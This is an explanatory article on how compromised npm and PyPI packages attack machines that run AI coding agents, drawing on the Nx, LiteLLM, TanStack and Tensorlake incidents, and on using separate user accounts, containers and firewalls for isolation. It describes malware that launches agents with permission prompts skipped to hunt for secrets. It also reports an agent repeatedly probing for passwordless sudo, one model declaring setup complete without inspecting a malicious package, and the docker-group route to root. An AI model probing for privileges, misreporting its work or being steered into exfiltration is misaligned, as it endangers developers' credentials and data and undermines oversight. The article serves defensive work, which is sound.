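# Containers and restricted user accounts as protection against compromised packages in AI coding agents

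## What can a malicious package do when a coding agent installs it?

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read and edit files and run commands for programming work. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Cursor. Given a request such as "set up this project", the agent reads the project's documentation, runs the commands it finds there, checks the output and continues until the project works or it gets stuck. Many of those commands fetch software packages, which are bundles of reusable code published by other people. A compromised package is one that an attacker has added malicious code to, often in a new version of a package that was previously trustworthy. Once it arrives, the malicious code can do almost everything the developer can, unless a restricted user account, container or virtual machine limits it.

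On Linux and macOS, every account has a user ID (UID), a number that the kernel, the core of the operating system, uses to decide what the account's processes may do. When one program starts another, the new process normally gets the same UID. It also gets a copy of the first program's environment variables, named text values in which developers often keep passwords and access tokens. So if a developer starts an agent from a terminal, the agent starts a package manager, and the package manager starts a script that came with a package, all of them run under the developer's UID. The kernel's ordinary permission check therefore gives the script the same access as the developer's own editor.

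In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, treats these inherited permissions as the root of the risk in coding agents. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) makes the same point about package installs. Some agents limit the environment variables they pass on. Codex has a setting that can pass on all variables, a minimal set or none, and can remove those with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*). This setting does not protect files.

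### From install command to running code

npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, shows how a stranger's code gets from a public server to a running process. A project's `package.json` file lists the packages it needs, usually with a range of acceptable versions. A second file, `package-lock.json`, records the exact versions from an earlier install. If those still fit the ranges, npm installs them again; if they don't, it picks new ones. A package that the agent adds by name has no entry in the lockfile yet, and npm will in most cases take the version that its publisher has tagged "latest". A malicious release can therefore reach a machine within minutes of publication. npm has an option, `min-release-age`, that rules out versions younger than a chosen number of days, but it is empty by default.

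npm then works out what the chosen packages need in their turn. Its documentation gives a small example: package A needs B and C, B also needs C, and C needs D. Whoever asks for A gets all four, although A's own list never mentions D. Real trees are larger. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, took 50 popular npm packages and counted on average 30.9 direct dependencies and 52.8 transitive ones, meaning packages that only other packages asked for. The averages hide a very wide spread, and they include development dependencies, which npm installs for people working on a package but not for people who merely use it. Even so, a developer who types one name usually takes on dozens of publishers.

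Next, npm downloads each package as a compressed archive and unpacks it into the project's `node_modules` folder. It then automatically runs any install scripts the packages declare, in the order `preinstall`, `install`, `postinstall`. If a package has a file called `binding.gyp` and no install or preinstall script of its own, npm supplies a script that compiles the package's native code. Compiling is the legitimate use of install scripts, since some packages, such as database libraries, contain C or C++ code that npm has to build for the user's machine. But the scripts are ordinary shell commands. Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* emphasizes that they have the full privileges of whoever ran the install, and that any package in the dependency tree could declare them, including packages nobody chose. The scripts can also expose secrets, because they inherit the parent process's environment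 variables by default, according to the Yarn-hosted documentation for npm's script-running library.

Attackers like install scripts because they run without waiting for somebody to use the package, as GitHub, which runs npm, observes. In July 2026 GitHub closed most of this route with npm 12, which skips the install scripts of dependencies unless the project has explicitly allowed them (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). The block also covers the implicit compile step, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). By default, npm 12 also stops fetching dependencies directly from Git repositories, because a configuration file in such a repository could substitute a different program for Git and run code even with scripts off.

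npm ties each script approval to the exact version the developer reviewed, so a tampered later version isn't approved automatically unless someone has chosen the looser, name-only form. This protection has two gaps. First, older versions of npm are still in use, and npm 11.16 and later 11.x releases print a warning but run unapproved scripts anyway. ApostropheCMS, which makes a web publishing system, says these releases ship with Node.js up to version 26. Second, approving a script is itself a shell command that edits `package.json`, so an agent that runs into a missing native component can approve the script and carry on.

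Blocking install scripts also doesn't stop malicious code that runs when a program later imports the package. On import, JavaScript immediately executes any code in the module that is outside a function. The security company Checkmarx expected malware to shift to running on import in response to npm 12. An attack on 14 July 2026 already worked this way. The attacker published five poisoned versions of packages from the AsyncAPI project, and Microsoft (2026) found no install scripts in any of them. The malicious code ran on import and started a hidden background process, so npm's option to ignore scripts made no difference. With a coding agent, import follows soon after installation, because the agent's next step is usually to run the tests or start the program.

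Likewise, pip can run a Python package's `setup.py` while installing it from source, and Python runs the code in the package's `__init__.py` when a program first imports it. Refusing to build from source stops `setup.py` from running but not `__init__.py`.

### What lies within reach

A typical developer's home folder holds credentials for many other systems. The `.ssh` folder contains private keys for servers and code repositories. `.aws/credentials` and the equivalent Google and Kubernetes files hold credentials for cloud accounts and clusters. `.npmrc` may contain a token for publishing packages, which a thief could use to release infected versions under the developer's name. Browser profiles contain saved passwords, and projects often keep API keys and database passwords in a plain text `.env` file. Because a developer's projects usually sit under one account, code that arrives through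 one project can read the source code and `.env` files of all the others.

The malware framework in the AsyncAPI packages contained code to look for most of the files above, passwords saved in several browsers, and more than 100 environment variables, including tokens for GitHub, npm, the large cloud providers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The attacker had left this code switched off in the version that Microsoft analysed, but the framework's remote-control channel was active.

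The rights that let the code read files also let it change files that run later. NVIDIA names `~/.zshrc`, which the shell executes whenever a terminal opens, and `~/.local/bin`, where an attacker can place a doctored copy of `python` or `node`. An attacker can also change an address in Git's settings file to redirect data to themselves. The code can open network connections and delete whatever the developer can delete. Other users' private files and the system's own files stay out of reach, unless the attacker finds a flaw in the kernel or a way to become administrator. On a laptop with one user, the protected files are mainly the system's own, which are the easiest to reinstall.

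### What the agent changes

These risks already existed when people typed the commands themselves. Hardly anyone reads the source of eighty packages before installing them, but a person at least glances at the command and may notice a misspelled name or an odd web address. Bagmar and Saraf wanted to know whether agents notice such things.

They built twelve small Python projects, each with a trap in its documentation or configuration. They gave every agent the same request to read the files, install the dependencies and check that the main module imports, with no hint about security. They tested seven models (one of them Cursor's automatic model selector) in four harnesses, the programs that run a model's commands and manage its permissions. This made nine combinations of model and harness, each run ten or thirty times per trap. They counted a trap as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged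 the problem before installing. A later warning counted as a failure because an attacker's code could already have run.

| Trap | Runs caught, across the nine combinations |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling (`tranformers`) | 29 or 30 of 30 everywhere |
| Missing or misplaced separator (`azurecore` for `azure-core`) | from 2 of 30 (Cursor) to 30 of 30 |
| Extra package server at a local address | 10 of 10 for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, 0 to 3 of 10 elsewhere |
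| Extra package server at a public web address | 10 of 10 in three combinations, 0 of 10 in six |
| Extra package server hidden in `requirements.txt` | 10 of 10 for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, 0 to 6 of 10 elsewhere |
| Version with a published vulnerability | 0 of 30 everywhere |
| Install command suggested by an error message | 10 of 10 everywhere |

Agents are good at noticing misspelled package names but poor at checking where a package comes from. With the local server, success depended on whether the model inspected the package's contents. Opus 4.8 downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it, found code that searched the environment for secrets, and refused to install it. In a failing run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never looked inside the package and reported that setup was complete.

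Detection depended on the harness as well as the model. When Bagmar and Saraf gave Opus 4.8 the same project with the local server, it detected the trap in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. They attribute the difference to the pause Claude Code makes before it executes a command. That may be right, but the harnesses also differ in their system prompts and tools, so the experiment doesn't quite show which part of the harness matters. Copilot CLI did better on another trap, where Sonnet 4.6 caught the public server in every Copilot CLI run and in no Claude Code run.

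Instructions helped agents detect only the danger they mentioned. Prompts about untrusted sources raised detection of the hidden server from 0 to 93 percent across three Codex models, but detection of the vulnerable version stayed at zero. The source attacks also worked on npm and on Cargo, the package manager for Rust. The npm test dates from June 2026, before npm 12, and relied on a `postinstall` script. npm 12 would skip that script by default.

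These results are for the models of that month, mostly with one example per trap. There was no human control group, so they can't show how much worse agents are than people. A bigger limitation for compromised packages is that every trap in the study leaves a visible clue, such as a wrong name, a strange server or a version with a known flaw. A hijacked release of a popular package has the right name, comes from the official registry and isn't in any vulnerability database for its first hours. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a 400-line checker that inspects install commands before they run. It stopped ten of the eleven traps they tried it on, but a fresh hijacked release would pass all seven of its checks.

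### Permission prompts and isolation

Most coding agents can ask the developer before they run a command. If the command is `npm install`, the developer sees only the command, not the code it installs, and has little basis for judging whether it is safe. NVIDIA warns that people who must approve many actions in a row start approving them without looking, and many turn the prompts off altogether. Claude Code has the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` for this, Copilot CLI has `--yolo`, and Cursor's command-line agent has `--force`. Claude Code also has an automatic mode in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, reviews each action instead of the developer.

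A permission check determines whether a command runs, whoever answers it. Anthropic distinguishes this from isolation, which restricts what the command can reach once it is running. The difference matters a great deal with packages because the harm happens several steps below the approved command. An agent can inspect `npm install` before starting it, but npm then starts other processes that the agent's own checks can't monitor or control. A sandbox, in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a program can reach, also applies to those later processes. If it hides the `.ssh` folder, a malicious script can't read the keys, regardless of who approved the install or whether the code ran during installation or on import.

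OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* describes a sandbox, which typically confines the agent to the current workspace, and a separate approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask. Network access is off by default, which is a problem for a first install because it has to download something. Anthropic tells users who skip permissions to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start with permissions skipped as root, the administrator account. Anthropic also warns that a sandbox with network access can still leak anything the agent can read, and that code inside can still alter a project folder if the developer has made it writable.

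## What have recent attacks on packages actually done?

How much a sandbox has to block depends on what malicious packages do once they run. Most malware on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a more dangerous kind of attack, in which attackers insert malware into packages already widely used. They get in through a project's badly secured release process or with access tokens stolen from a developer's machine, and the tokens stolen in one attack can be used to carry out the next.

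Between August 2025 and October 2026 these attacks did six things on developers' machines. Together the six make a practical test for any sandbox:

1. Read secrets: collect keys, tokens and passwords from files, environment variables and other programs.
2. Send them out: move them to a place where the attacker can get them.
3. Republish itself: use stolen publishing rights to release infected versions of the victim's own packages.
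4. Plant files that run later: alter a shell start-up file, an editor setting or something similar, so that the attacker's commands run again.
5. Start a background service: leave a process running after the install has finished.
6. Delete files: destroy the developer's data, or arrange to do so under some condition.

### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a tool for building large JavaScript projects, with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker used a stolen npm token to publish malicious versions of Nx and several related packages. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's post-mortem, traces the theft to an automated check on pull requests (changes that outsiders propose to a project). The check inserted each pull request's title into a shell script, so the attacker wrote a title that contained commands. Those commands ran with the project's rights and triggered the publishing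 workflow, which held the token.

Strumpflohner says the bad versions were online for four hours. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, gives five hours and 20 minutes, but counts until the Nx team cut off the compromised account. In Kurmi's timeline, npm removed the bad versions of the main package after a little over four hours, which matches Strumpflohner's figure. npm did not take down some of the related packages until the next morning, almost twelve hours after the attack began.

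The malware was a post-install script that ran on Linux and macOS and quit on Windows. It copied the environment variables and the npm settings file, and obtained a GitHub token by running GitHub's own command-line tool. Then it looked for the AI agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission prompts turned off, using flags such as `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and instructed it to search the disk for cryptocurrency wallets, private keys and `.env` files and list their locations. Developers who had always kept the prompts on were not protected, because the malware chose the settings.

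The script created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded the data there, where anyone could read it. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* reports over 1,400 of these repositories. GitHub hid them about ten and a half hours after the first malicious release. Two days later, attackers used the leaked GitHub credentials to make private company repositories public. The script also added a shutdown command to the start-up files of two common shells, so every new terminal window would try to switch the computer off.

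Some victims never asked for the package and were compromised just by opening the editor VS Code. Certain versions of the editor's Nx extension fetched the latest Nx whenever the extension started, only to check the version number.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's own account, identifies Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities, as the likely origin of the attack. LiteLLM's build system did not require a specific version of Trivy, and it used one that attackers had compromised. The build system also kept long-lived publishing credentials in environment variables, where the scanner could read them.

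In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the proxy server module and ran only when a program imported that module. Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file to the folder where Python keeps installed packages. Python reads such files every time it starts and executes any lines of code in them, so any Python program in the same environment started the malware, even if it didn't use LiteLLM.

According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the company noticed the malware after a plugin running inside the coding tool Cursor pulled in LiteLLM as a dependency of a dependency. Because of a mistake by the attacker, the `.pth` file started a second Python process, which read the same file and started a third, and so on until the machine crashed. Without this bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

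The payload gathered SSH keys, cloud credentials, `.env` files, database passwords, shell history and wallet files, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own. It then tried to install a background service through systemd, the service manager on most Linux distributions, as a user service, which belongs to a single account and needs no administrator rights. If the machine had credentials for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many computers, the payload read all the secrets in the cluster and tried to start a privileged container on every computer in it, with that computer's whole file system mounted inside.

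Accounts differ on how long the compromised LiteLLM versions were online and how often they were downloaded. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, based on PyPI's public download logs. PyPI reports two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures probably deserve the most weight because it runs the registry and imposed the quarantine, though it doesn't explain the gap. Neither download figure is a count of people, because many downloads come from automated build systems.

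The attack spread so fast because most projects accept new versions automatically. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of all LiteLLM installs take the newest release. FutureSearch found that 88 percent of the 2,337 packages that directly depend on LiteLLM would have allowed the malicious versions. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected only because the company had specified the exact version of each package in it.

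### TanStack and the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, May 2026

TanStack publishes popular libraries for building web interfaces. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker released 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, according to the maintainers' advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026).

TanStack's *Postmortem* describes how an attacker published malicious packages without stealing a password or a stored token. TanStack builds its packages on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds. The attacker opened a pull request, and a workflow that measures package sizes ran the proposed code. This code put malicious files into a cache that the release workflow also used. About eight hours later, a maintainer merged someone else's harmless change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded and ran the malicious files, which extracted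 a short-lived publishing token from the build machine's memory. The malware then used that token to upload packages directly to npm.

Each malicious version listed an extra optional dependency, which npm fetched from GitHub. A script in this dependency started the payload and was written to fail afterward. npm doesn't stop an install when an optional dependency fails, so it discarded the files and finished normally, leaving no trace of the dependency in `node_modules`.

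The payload searched for SSH keys and for cloud, Kubernetes, GitHub and npm credentials. It sent what it found through the file servers of Session, an encrypted messenger. It then looked up in the npm registry which packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same infection, which makes it a worm. By the end of the day, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages. The affected packages included the official TypeScript client of the AI company Mistral and 57 from the automation company UiPath.

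Unit 42 also found that the payload included a background service, which contacted GitHub every 60 seconds with the stolen token. The service deleted the user's home folder if GitHub rejected the token, and shut itself down if nothing happened for 24 hours. TanStack's maintainers told affected users to replace all their credentials immediately, but anyone who revoked the GitHub token while the service was still running would have lost their files, so the safe order is to stop the service before revoking the token.

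An outside researcher reported the attack less than half an hour after it began. According to TanStack's post-mortem, this was partly luck, because the malware had broken the project's tests and a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. The packages stayed installable for hours after the discovery because npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on, so npm's staff had to remove the files. The post-mortem doesn't include how many people downloaded them.

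Some of the losses became public. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the attack led to a ransom incident confined to the company's GitHub environment. Unit 42 attributes the worm to a group called TeamPCP and cites an analysis linking the group to the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM as well. Vanderlee and Carrera (2026), writing for Google's threat intelligence staff, say in *Batten Down Your Packages* that the group sells stolen credentials or works with ransomware and extortion gangs. A token that leaks from a laptop can therefore end up with criminals who had no part in the original attack.

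### Two devices at OpenAI

The best-documented loss from the TanStack attack was at OpenAI, which makes a coding agent. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and some of the internal source code repositories those employees could open. It took a limited amount of credential material from the repositories. OpenAI found no sign that the attacker had reached customer data or production systems, altered its software or used the stolen credentials. This is the company's own account, though it brought in an outside forensics firm.

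The affected repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its macOS, Windows, iOS and Android applications. Operating systems use these signatures to check who made a program, so a thief with a certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI saw no such misuse, but it replaced the certificates and re-signed all its applications. It didn't cancel the old macOS certificate immediately, because macOS might then have blocked people from installing or first opening genuine copies. Instead, it stopped Apple's system from approving new software under that certificate and gave Mac users until 12 June 2026 to update. The applications that needed updating included the Codex app and its command-line tool.

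OpenAI was already preparing for this kind of attack. In March 2026, an attacker had taken over a maintainer's account and published malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library with over 100 million downloads a week. OpenAI then sped up several protections, including a package manager setting that refuses very new releases. It introduced them in phases, and the two devices had not yet received the new configuration, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. That is believable, since the downloaded versions were at most hours old when the whole industry learned about them.

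OpenAI does not say whether a person or an agent started the installs. The malware had the employee's rights either way.

### Later waves, up to Tensorlake in October 2026

The day after the TanStack attack, someone published the worm's complete source code on GitHub. The copies there later disappeared, but anyone could have saved the code by then, and Unit 42 warns that the worm's presence no longer identifies the group behind an attack. On 19 May, an attacker used a hijacked maintainer account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour. That version of the worm also queried password managers such as 1Password and Bitwarden through their command-line tools. On 1 June, a descendant of the worm appeared in at least 32 Red Hat packages, and in August Microsoft identified another variant in more than 400 packages from unrelated publishers.

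In October the Shai-Hulud worm reached Tensorlake, a company whose products include cloud sandboxes. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), the first malicious change to the company's repository was made on 7 October. A day later the project's own release workflow published the infected version of the package, 0.5.144. A preinstall script launched the worm, which collected tokens, keys, messaging data and the configuration files of Claude, Cursor and other AI coding tools. It sent them to a server controlled by the attacker, with public GitHub repositories as a fallback.

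The Tensorlake worm covered nearly all six actions. It could republish the victim's packages, and it wrote settings files into project folders so it would run again when someone opened the project in Claude Code or VS Code. As in May, a background monitor checked the stolen GitHub token. This time, if the token was revoked, the monitor would run whatever code the attacker had supplied, which was probably destructive.

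### What the preventive controls can and cannot stop

A minimum release age, also called a cooldown, is the simplest control that would have prevented many of these installs. PyPI gives three days as an example, and Vanderlee and Carrera recommend at least 24 hours. Either would have kept out the malicious versions of Nx, LiteLLM and TanStack, because people discovered all of them on the first day.

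A cooldown only works if somebody finds the malware before the cooldown ends. People noticed the LiteLLM attack because it crashed machines and the TanStack attack because it broke tests, but the next attack may do neither. Cooldowns also delay urgent fixes, so the update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip them for security updates by default. A developer can override the cooldown for a single install with one option, and so can an agent trying to install the newest version. Vanderlee and Carrera add that old versions of some package managers ignore the cooldown setting without a warning.

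Lockfiles help too, if they record a checksum for each package as well as its version. PyPI points out that the common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions. Even with checksums, lockfiles don't cover new packages or updates. Since July 2026, PyPI has also rejected new files for any release more than 14 days old, so an attacker with a stolen token can't add a malicious file to a version people have trusted for months.

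Blocking install scripts would have stopped the malware in the Nx, Tensorlake and TanStack attacks, which all relied on them. TanStack's maintainers recommended it as a temporary measure. npm 12 blocks install scripts and Git dependencies by default, and either default would have stopped the TanStack infection, which needed both. The Tensorlake attacker still used a preinstall script three months after npm 12 came out, presumably because many people hadn't upgraded. Blocking install scripts would not have stopped the LiteLLM malware, because the installer only had to copy a file into place, and Python then ran it.

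The defaults differ between package managers:

| Package manager | Install scripts of dependencies | Minimum release age |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Blocked unless the project allows them | Available, but not set by default |
| pnpm | Blocked by default since version 10 | Available as `minimumReleaseAge` |
| Bun | Run only for packages on a trusted list | Available as `minimumReleaseAge` |

A provenance attestation is a signed record of the repository and automated workflow that produced a package. The malicious Nx versions had none, so the maintainers could tell they hadn't come from the project's own build system. npm still installed them because it doesn't require attestations.

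After the LiteLLM attack, FutureSearch argued that trusted publishing would have prevented it. With trusted publishing, a registry accepts releases from a named build workflow, which proves its identity with a short-lived token, so there is no permanent password to steal. TanStack already used trusted publishing, but its attacker took over the workflow. The malicious packages had valid attestations, which accurately recorded that TanStack's official workflow had built them. Unit 42 had not seen an npm worm achieve this before. It blames a setting that trusted the entire repository instead of one workflow on a protected branch, but a narrower setting would probably have accepted the token too, because it came from the official release workflow on the main branch. The Tensorlake worm could also generate attestations for the packages it republished.

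After it was attacked, Nx introduced manual approval for each release, which would be harder to get around. But a developer with hundreds of dependencies can't make every maintainer adopt it.

All these controls try to keep malicious code from starting. Once the code runs, a sandbox can still limit the six actions, even if nobody yet knows that the package is malicious, but its protection depends heavily on how the developer sets it up. Unit 42 observed the TanStack payload inside a container on a Kubernetes cluster, where an automated build had downloaded it. The payload searched for credentials there just as it did on an ordinary Windows machine, and the container could protect only credentials kept outside it.

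## What does a separate user account for the agent stop?

If the agent runs under its own account, the package managers, scripts and test programs it starts inherit that account's UID instead of the developer's. This separation needs no container or virtual machine, because Unix was built for many people to share one machine. Android isolates its apps similarly, with one user per app, according to the PyPI page for *A⁴U²*, a small tool that creates agent accounts on Linux.

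### What the kernel checks

Every file has an owner, a group, and three sets of permissions: one for the owner, one for the group and one for everybody else. According to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel uses the first set if the UID of the process matches the file's owner, the second if it doesn't but one of the process's groups matches the file's group, and the third otherwise. Before it reaches the file, the kernel goes through each directory on the path, and access fails with "Permission denied" if the process lacks search permission in any of them.

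Mode 0700 on a directory gives the owner full access and everyone else none. Suppose the developer's home directory, `/home/dev`, has this mode, and a malicious install script running under the agent's account tries to open `/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519`. The script can pass through `/` and `/home`, which are open to all accounts, but the kernel blocks it at `/home/dev` because its UID doesn't match the owner's. This one setting protects everything in the home directory, even `.env` files that some tool created with careless permissions. Only root's processes bypass the check.

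The kernel also lets an ordinary process send a signal to another, for instance to kill it, only if their UIDs match, according to the Linux manual's *kill(2)*. Malware in the agent's account therefore can't shut down the developer's editor or backup program.

A separate account also stops a malicious package from collecting the tokens in the developer's other terminal windows. Linux shows each process's environment variables in a file under `/proc`. According to the Linux manual's *ptrace(2)*, an unprivileged reader's user and group IDs must match those of the process. If the agent runs under the developer's account, they match, and the package can usually read any tokens in those variables. Many systems add a security module called Yama, which by default lets a process attach a debugger only to its own descendants, but Yama doesn't restrict reading environment variables.

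### A set-up in daily use

Illuminated Computing's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026) describes an arrangement its author had used for months on Debian 13. The author always runs Claude Code with permission prompts off. The author's own account holds AWS and Kubernetes credentials, SSH keys and `.env` files from dozens of customers, along with a browser signed in everywhere. That account can also run commands as root with `sudo`, without a password if the author has typed it recently.

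Claude Code therefore has its own account, with similar settings files but no secrets, and the author's home directory has mode 0700. To start work, the author opens a terminal tab, switches to the agent's account with `su` and starts a session with a yellow status bar that makes it easy to recognise. The first window is an ordinary shell, where the author reads the agent's changes and runs extra tests, and Claude Code runs in the second.

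The agent keeps its own copies of the projects in its own home directory. It has an SSH key that the author has registered with GitHub, but a password protects the key and the author does all the pushing and pulling. It has its own PostgreSQL users, which are not superusers, and its own development and test databases. It has no `sudo` rights and has to ask the author to run anything that needs them. For code that isn't ready to share, many of the agent's repositories have an extra Git remote (an address for exchanging changes) that points to the author's account on the same machine.

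If a compromised package ran inside this account, the six payload actions would turn out as follows:

| Payload action | Result in this set-up |
|---|---|
| Read secrets | Fails for the developer's home; works for everything in the agent's |
| Send them out | Works |
| Republish itself | Fails unless the malware finds a publishing token or captures the SSH key's password |
| Plant files that run later | Works in the agent's home and projects, not in the developer's home |
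| Start a background service | Works, but the service has only the agent's rights |
| Delete files | Limited to the agent's home, its copies of projects and its databases |

Most of the damage in the attacks of 2025 and 2026 came from credentials that wouldn't be in the agent's separate account. The Nx malware's trick of starting an AI agent with permission prompts turned off would also achieve little, because the new agent would run under the same UID as the malware. The TanStack worm's deletion routine would have emptied the agent's home folder, so the developer would have spent an afternoon reinstalling and lost any work they hadn't pulled yet.

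The account limits accidents in the same way. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac by running a command that listed three project folders and then `~/` (Willison, 2025). The shell replaces `~` with the home folder of the account running the command, so in a separate account `~/` would normally have referred to the agent's own home folder.

The SSH key is the weakness in this setup. The author types its password into a shell that runs under the agent's account, and malware there can change the shell's start-up file so that `git` or `ssh` runs a modified copy that records the password. A malicious package could do this today, though Illuminated Computing mentions a keylogger, half-jokingly, as something a future model might install. The key belongs to the author's own GitHub profile, so it may give access to far more repositories than the agent works on. The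 Tensorlake attack showed that a malicious change to a repository can be enough to get an infected package published.

The extra Git remote has a similar problem. Using it from the agent's side requires a login to the developer's account. Anyone who steals the credential for that login gets a full shell as the developer, unless the SSH server restricts the login to Git.

Reversing the direction fixes both problems. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News suggests adding the agent's copy as a remote of the developer's own repository. The developer then pulls the agent's changes, reviews them and pushes them to GitHub from their own account, so the agent needs no GitHub access. The pulled code can still do harm if the developer runs it, but the developer no longer has to type a password in the agent's account, where malicious code could steal it.

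### What stays open

The UID check only protects files whose permissions exclude other accounts. Much of the system's configuration is readable by everyone, and so is a home directory if its owner hasn't restricted access. In *Keeping secrets from Claude Code*, McCanna proposed a dedicated account combined with mode 600 on each project's `.env` file, which lets only the owner read it, but this protects only the files the developer remembers to restrict. The post then suggests mode 640 to deny the agent's group access "for extra certainty", but 640 is looser than 600 because it lets the file's group read it. If the agent is in that group, it can read the file.

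Shared temporary folders are another gap. Every account can write to `/tmp`, and programs often leave logs or working copies there that other accounts can read. Any folder the developer sets up for passing files to the agent creates the same gap.

A separate account doesn't stop the agent from connecting to services on localhost, the machine's own internal network address. A TCP port has no owner or permission bits, so any account can connect to a database or development server listening there, unless the service itself requires a password. The separate PostgreSQL users matter because an agent with a superuser's login could read all the developer's databases.

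The agent's own home directory also has to hold some secrets. Claude Code needs its login to Anthropic, and test programs may need API keys. Malware in the account can read these secrets and the source code, and send them anywhere. In Code of Honor's *Mike McQuaid on SandVault and git worktrees*, McQuaid, who helps maintain the package manager Homebrew, accepts the risk of leaking source code because the code is open source anyway, but a company with private code probably wouldn't.

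Environment variables can also carry secrets into the agent's account. *Running Claude Code as yourself*, a guide for macOS, uses `sudo -E` to start the agent, which passes on the developer's environment variables, and warns readers not to keep API tokens in them. The tool on PyPI drops every variable except the language and terminal settings and any others the developer names.

Finally, the agent's account must have no route to root. *Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account* (joshtronic, 2026) reports that an agent checked "on numerous occasions" whether it could use `sudo` without a password. Kernel flaws can also give root, and Illuminated Computing reports now installing updates by hand more often because of them.

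### Why the docker group amounts to root

Many projects need Docker, the most widely used program for running containers. Docker commands send requests to a background program, the Docker daemon, which starts the containers and normally runs as root. The requests go through a Unix socket, a connection point whose file permissions let members of the `docker` group use it. Adding the agent's account to this group is the easiest way to make Docker work, but it removes the protection of a separate account because the agent can then send requests to a program running as root.

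Docker can share any host folder with a container, including `/`, the top of the file system. Docker's security documentation says that a container started this way can alter the host's files without restriction. When the agent requests such a container, the kernel checks the rights of the Docker daemon, which runs as root, rather than the agent's. A malicious package could therefore mount the host's files, bypass the 0700 permissions on the developer's home directory, copy the SSH keys, and add a rule that gives the agent's account unlimited `sudo`, all without exploiting a flaw in Docker or the kernel.

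Docker warns that the docker group grants root-level privileges. It also describes how to password-protect the group, so that only a shell in which the user has typed the password can reach the daemon, but says this doesn't contain malicious code running as the same user. Such code can alter the shell's settings and wait for the user to type the password, just as with the SSH key. Docker recommends its rootless mode, in which the daemon runs without root privileges, or a virtual machine.

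Illuminated Computing calls Docker the biggest annoyance of the set-up. The author won't add the agent to the docker group and hadn't yet tried Docker's rootless mode. If rootless mode didn't work, the author would probably give the agent a spare laptop.

### McCanna's objections

McCanna gave up the dedicated account about a week after proposing it. In *A better way to limit Claude Code*, McCanna complains that the developer has to keep adjusting permissions so that the agent can work in a project without reading the secrets inside it, and that people tend to abandon security measures that cause this much friction. McCanna also objects that a separate account doesn't restrict network access, so the agent can still connect to any server and send data there.

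The first complaint is about sharing one project folder between two accounts. Separate Git clones leave little to adjust, because each account owns its own files. Projects also normally exclude `.env` files from Git, so these never reach the agent. However, work needs an extra commit and pull whenever it changes hands. *Running Claude Code as yourself* rejects this approach, arguing that people get more done when they and the agent can both freely edit the same files. That may be true for someone who edits alongside the agent all day, but a pull is little trouble for someone who gives the agent a task and reads the result later, and it is a natural time to review the changes.

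The second complaint is right that a separate account leaves the network open by default, but Linux firewalls can filter connections by account. In nftables, the current firewall system, a rule can match a connection's UID with `meta skuid`, as the nftables wiki's *Matching packet metainformation* shows. The older iptables has an equivalent. Only an administrator can change these rules, so malware in the agent's account can't switch them off. The bubblewrap command that McCanna recommends instead also leaves the network open.

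The A⁴U² page on PyPI gives four iptables rules for an account named `agent`. Two redirect its web traffic to a filtering proxy on the same machine, one allows DNS lookups (which translate server names into addresses), and the last drops everything else. The idea is good, but the rules need work. Linux redirects packets before it filters them, so the last rule also drops the traffic redirected to the proxy unless another rule allows it. The `iptables` command covers only IPv4, so on a network with IPv6 the account can still send unfiltered traffic over IPv6. Malware can also hide stolen data in the names it looks up. Once the rules are fixed, the last one also blocks access to TCP services on localhost, except any the developer allows.

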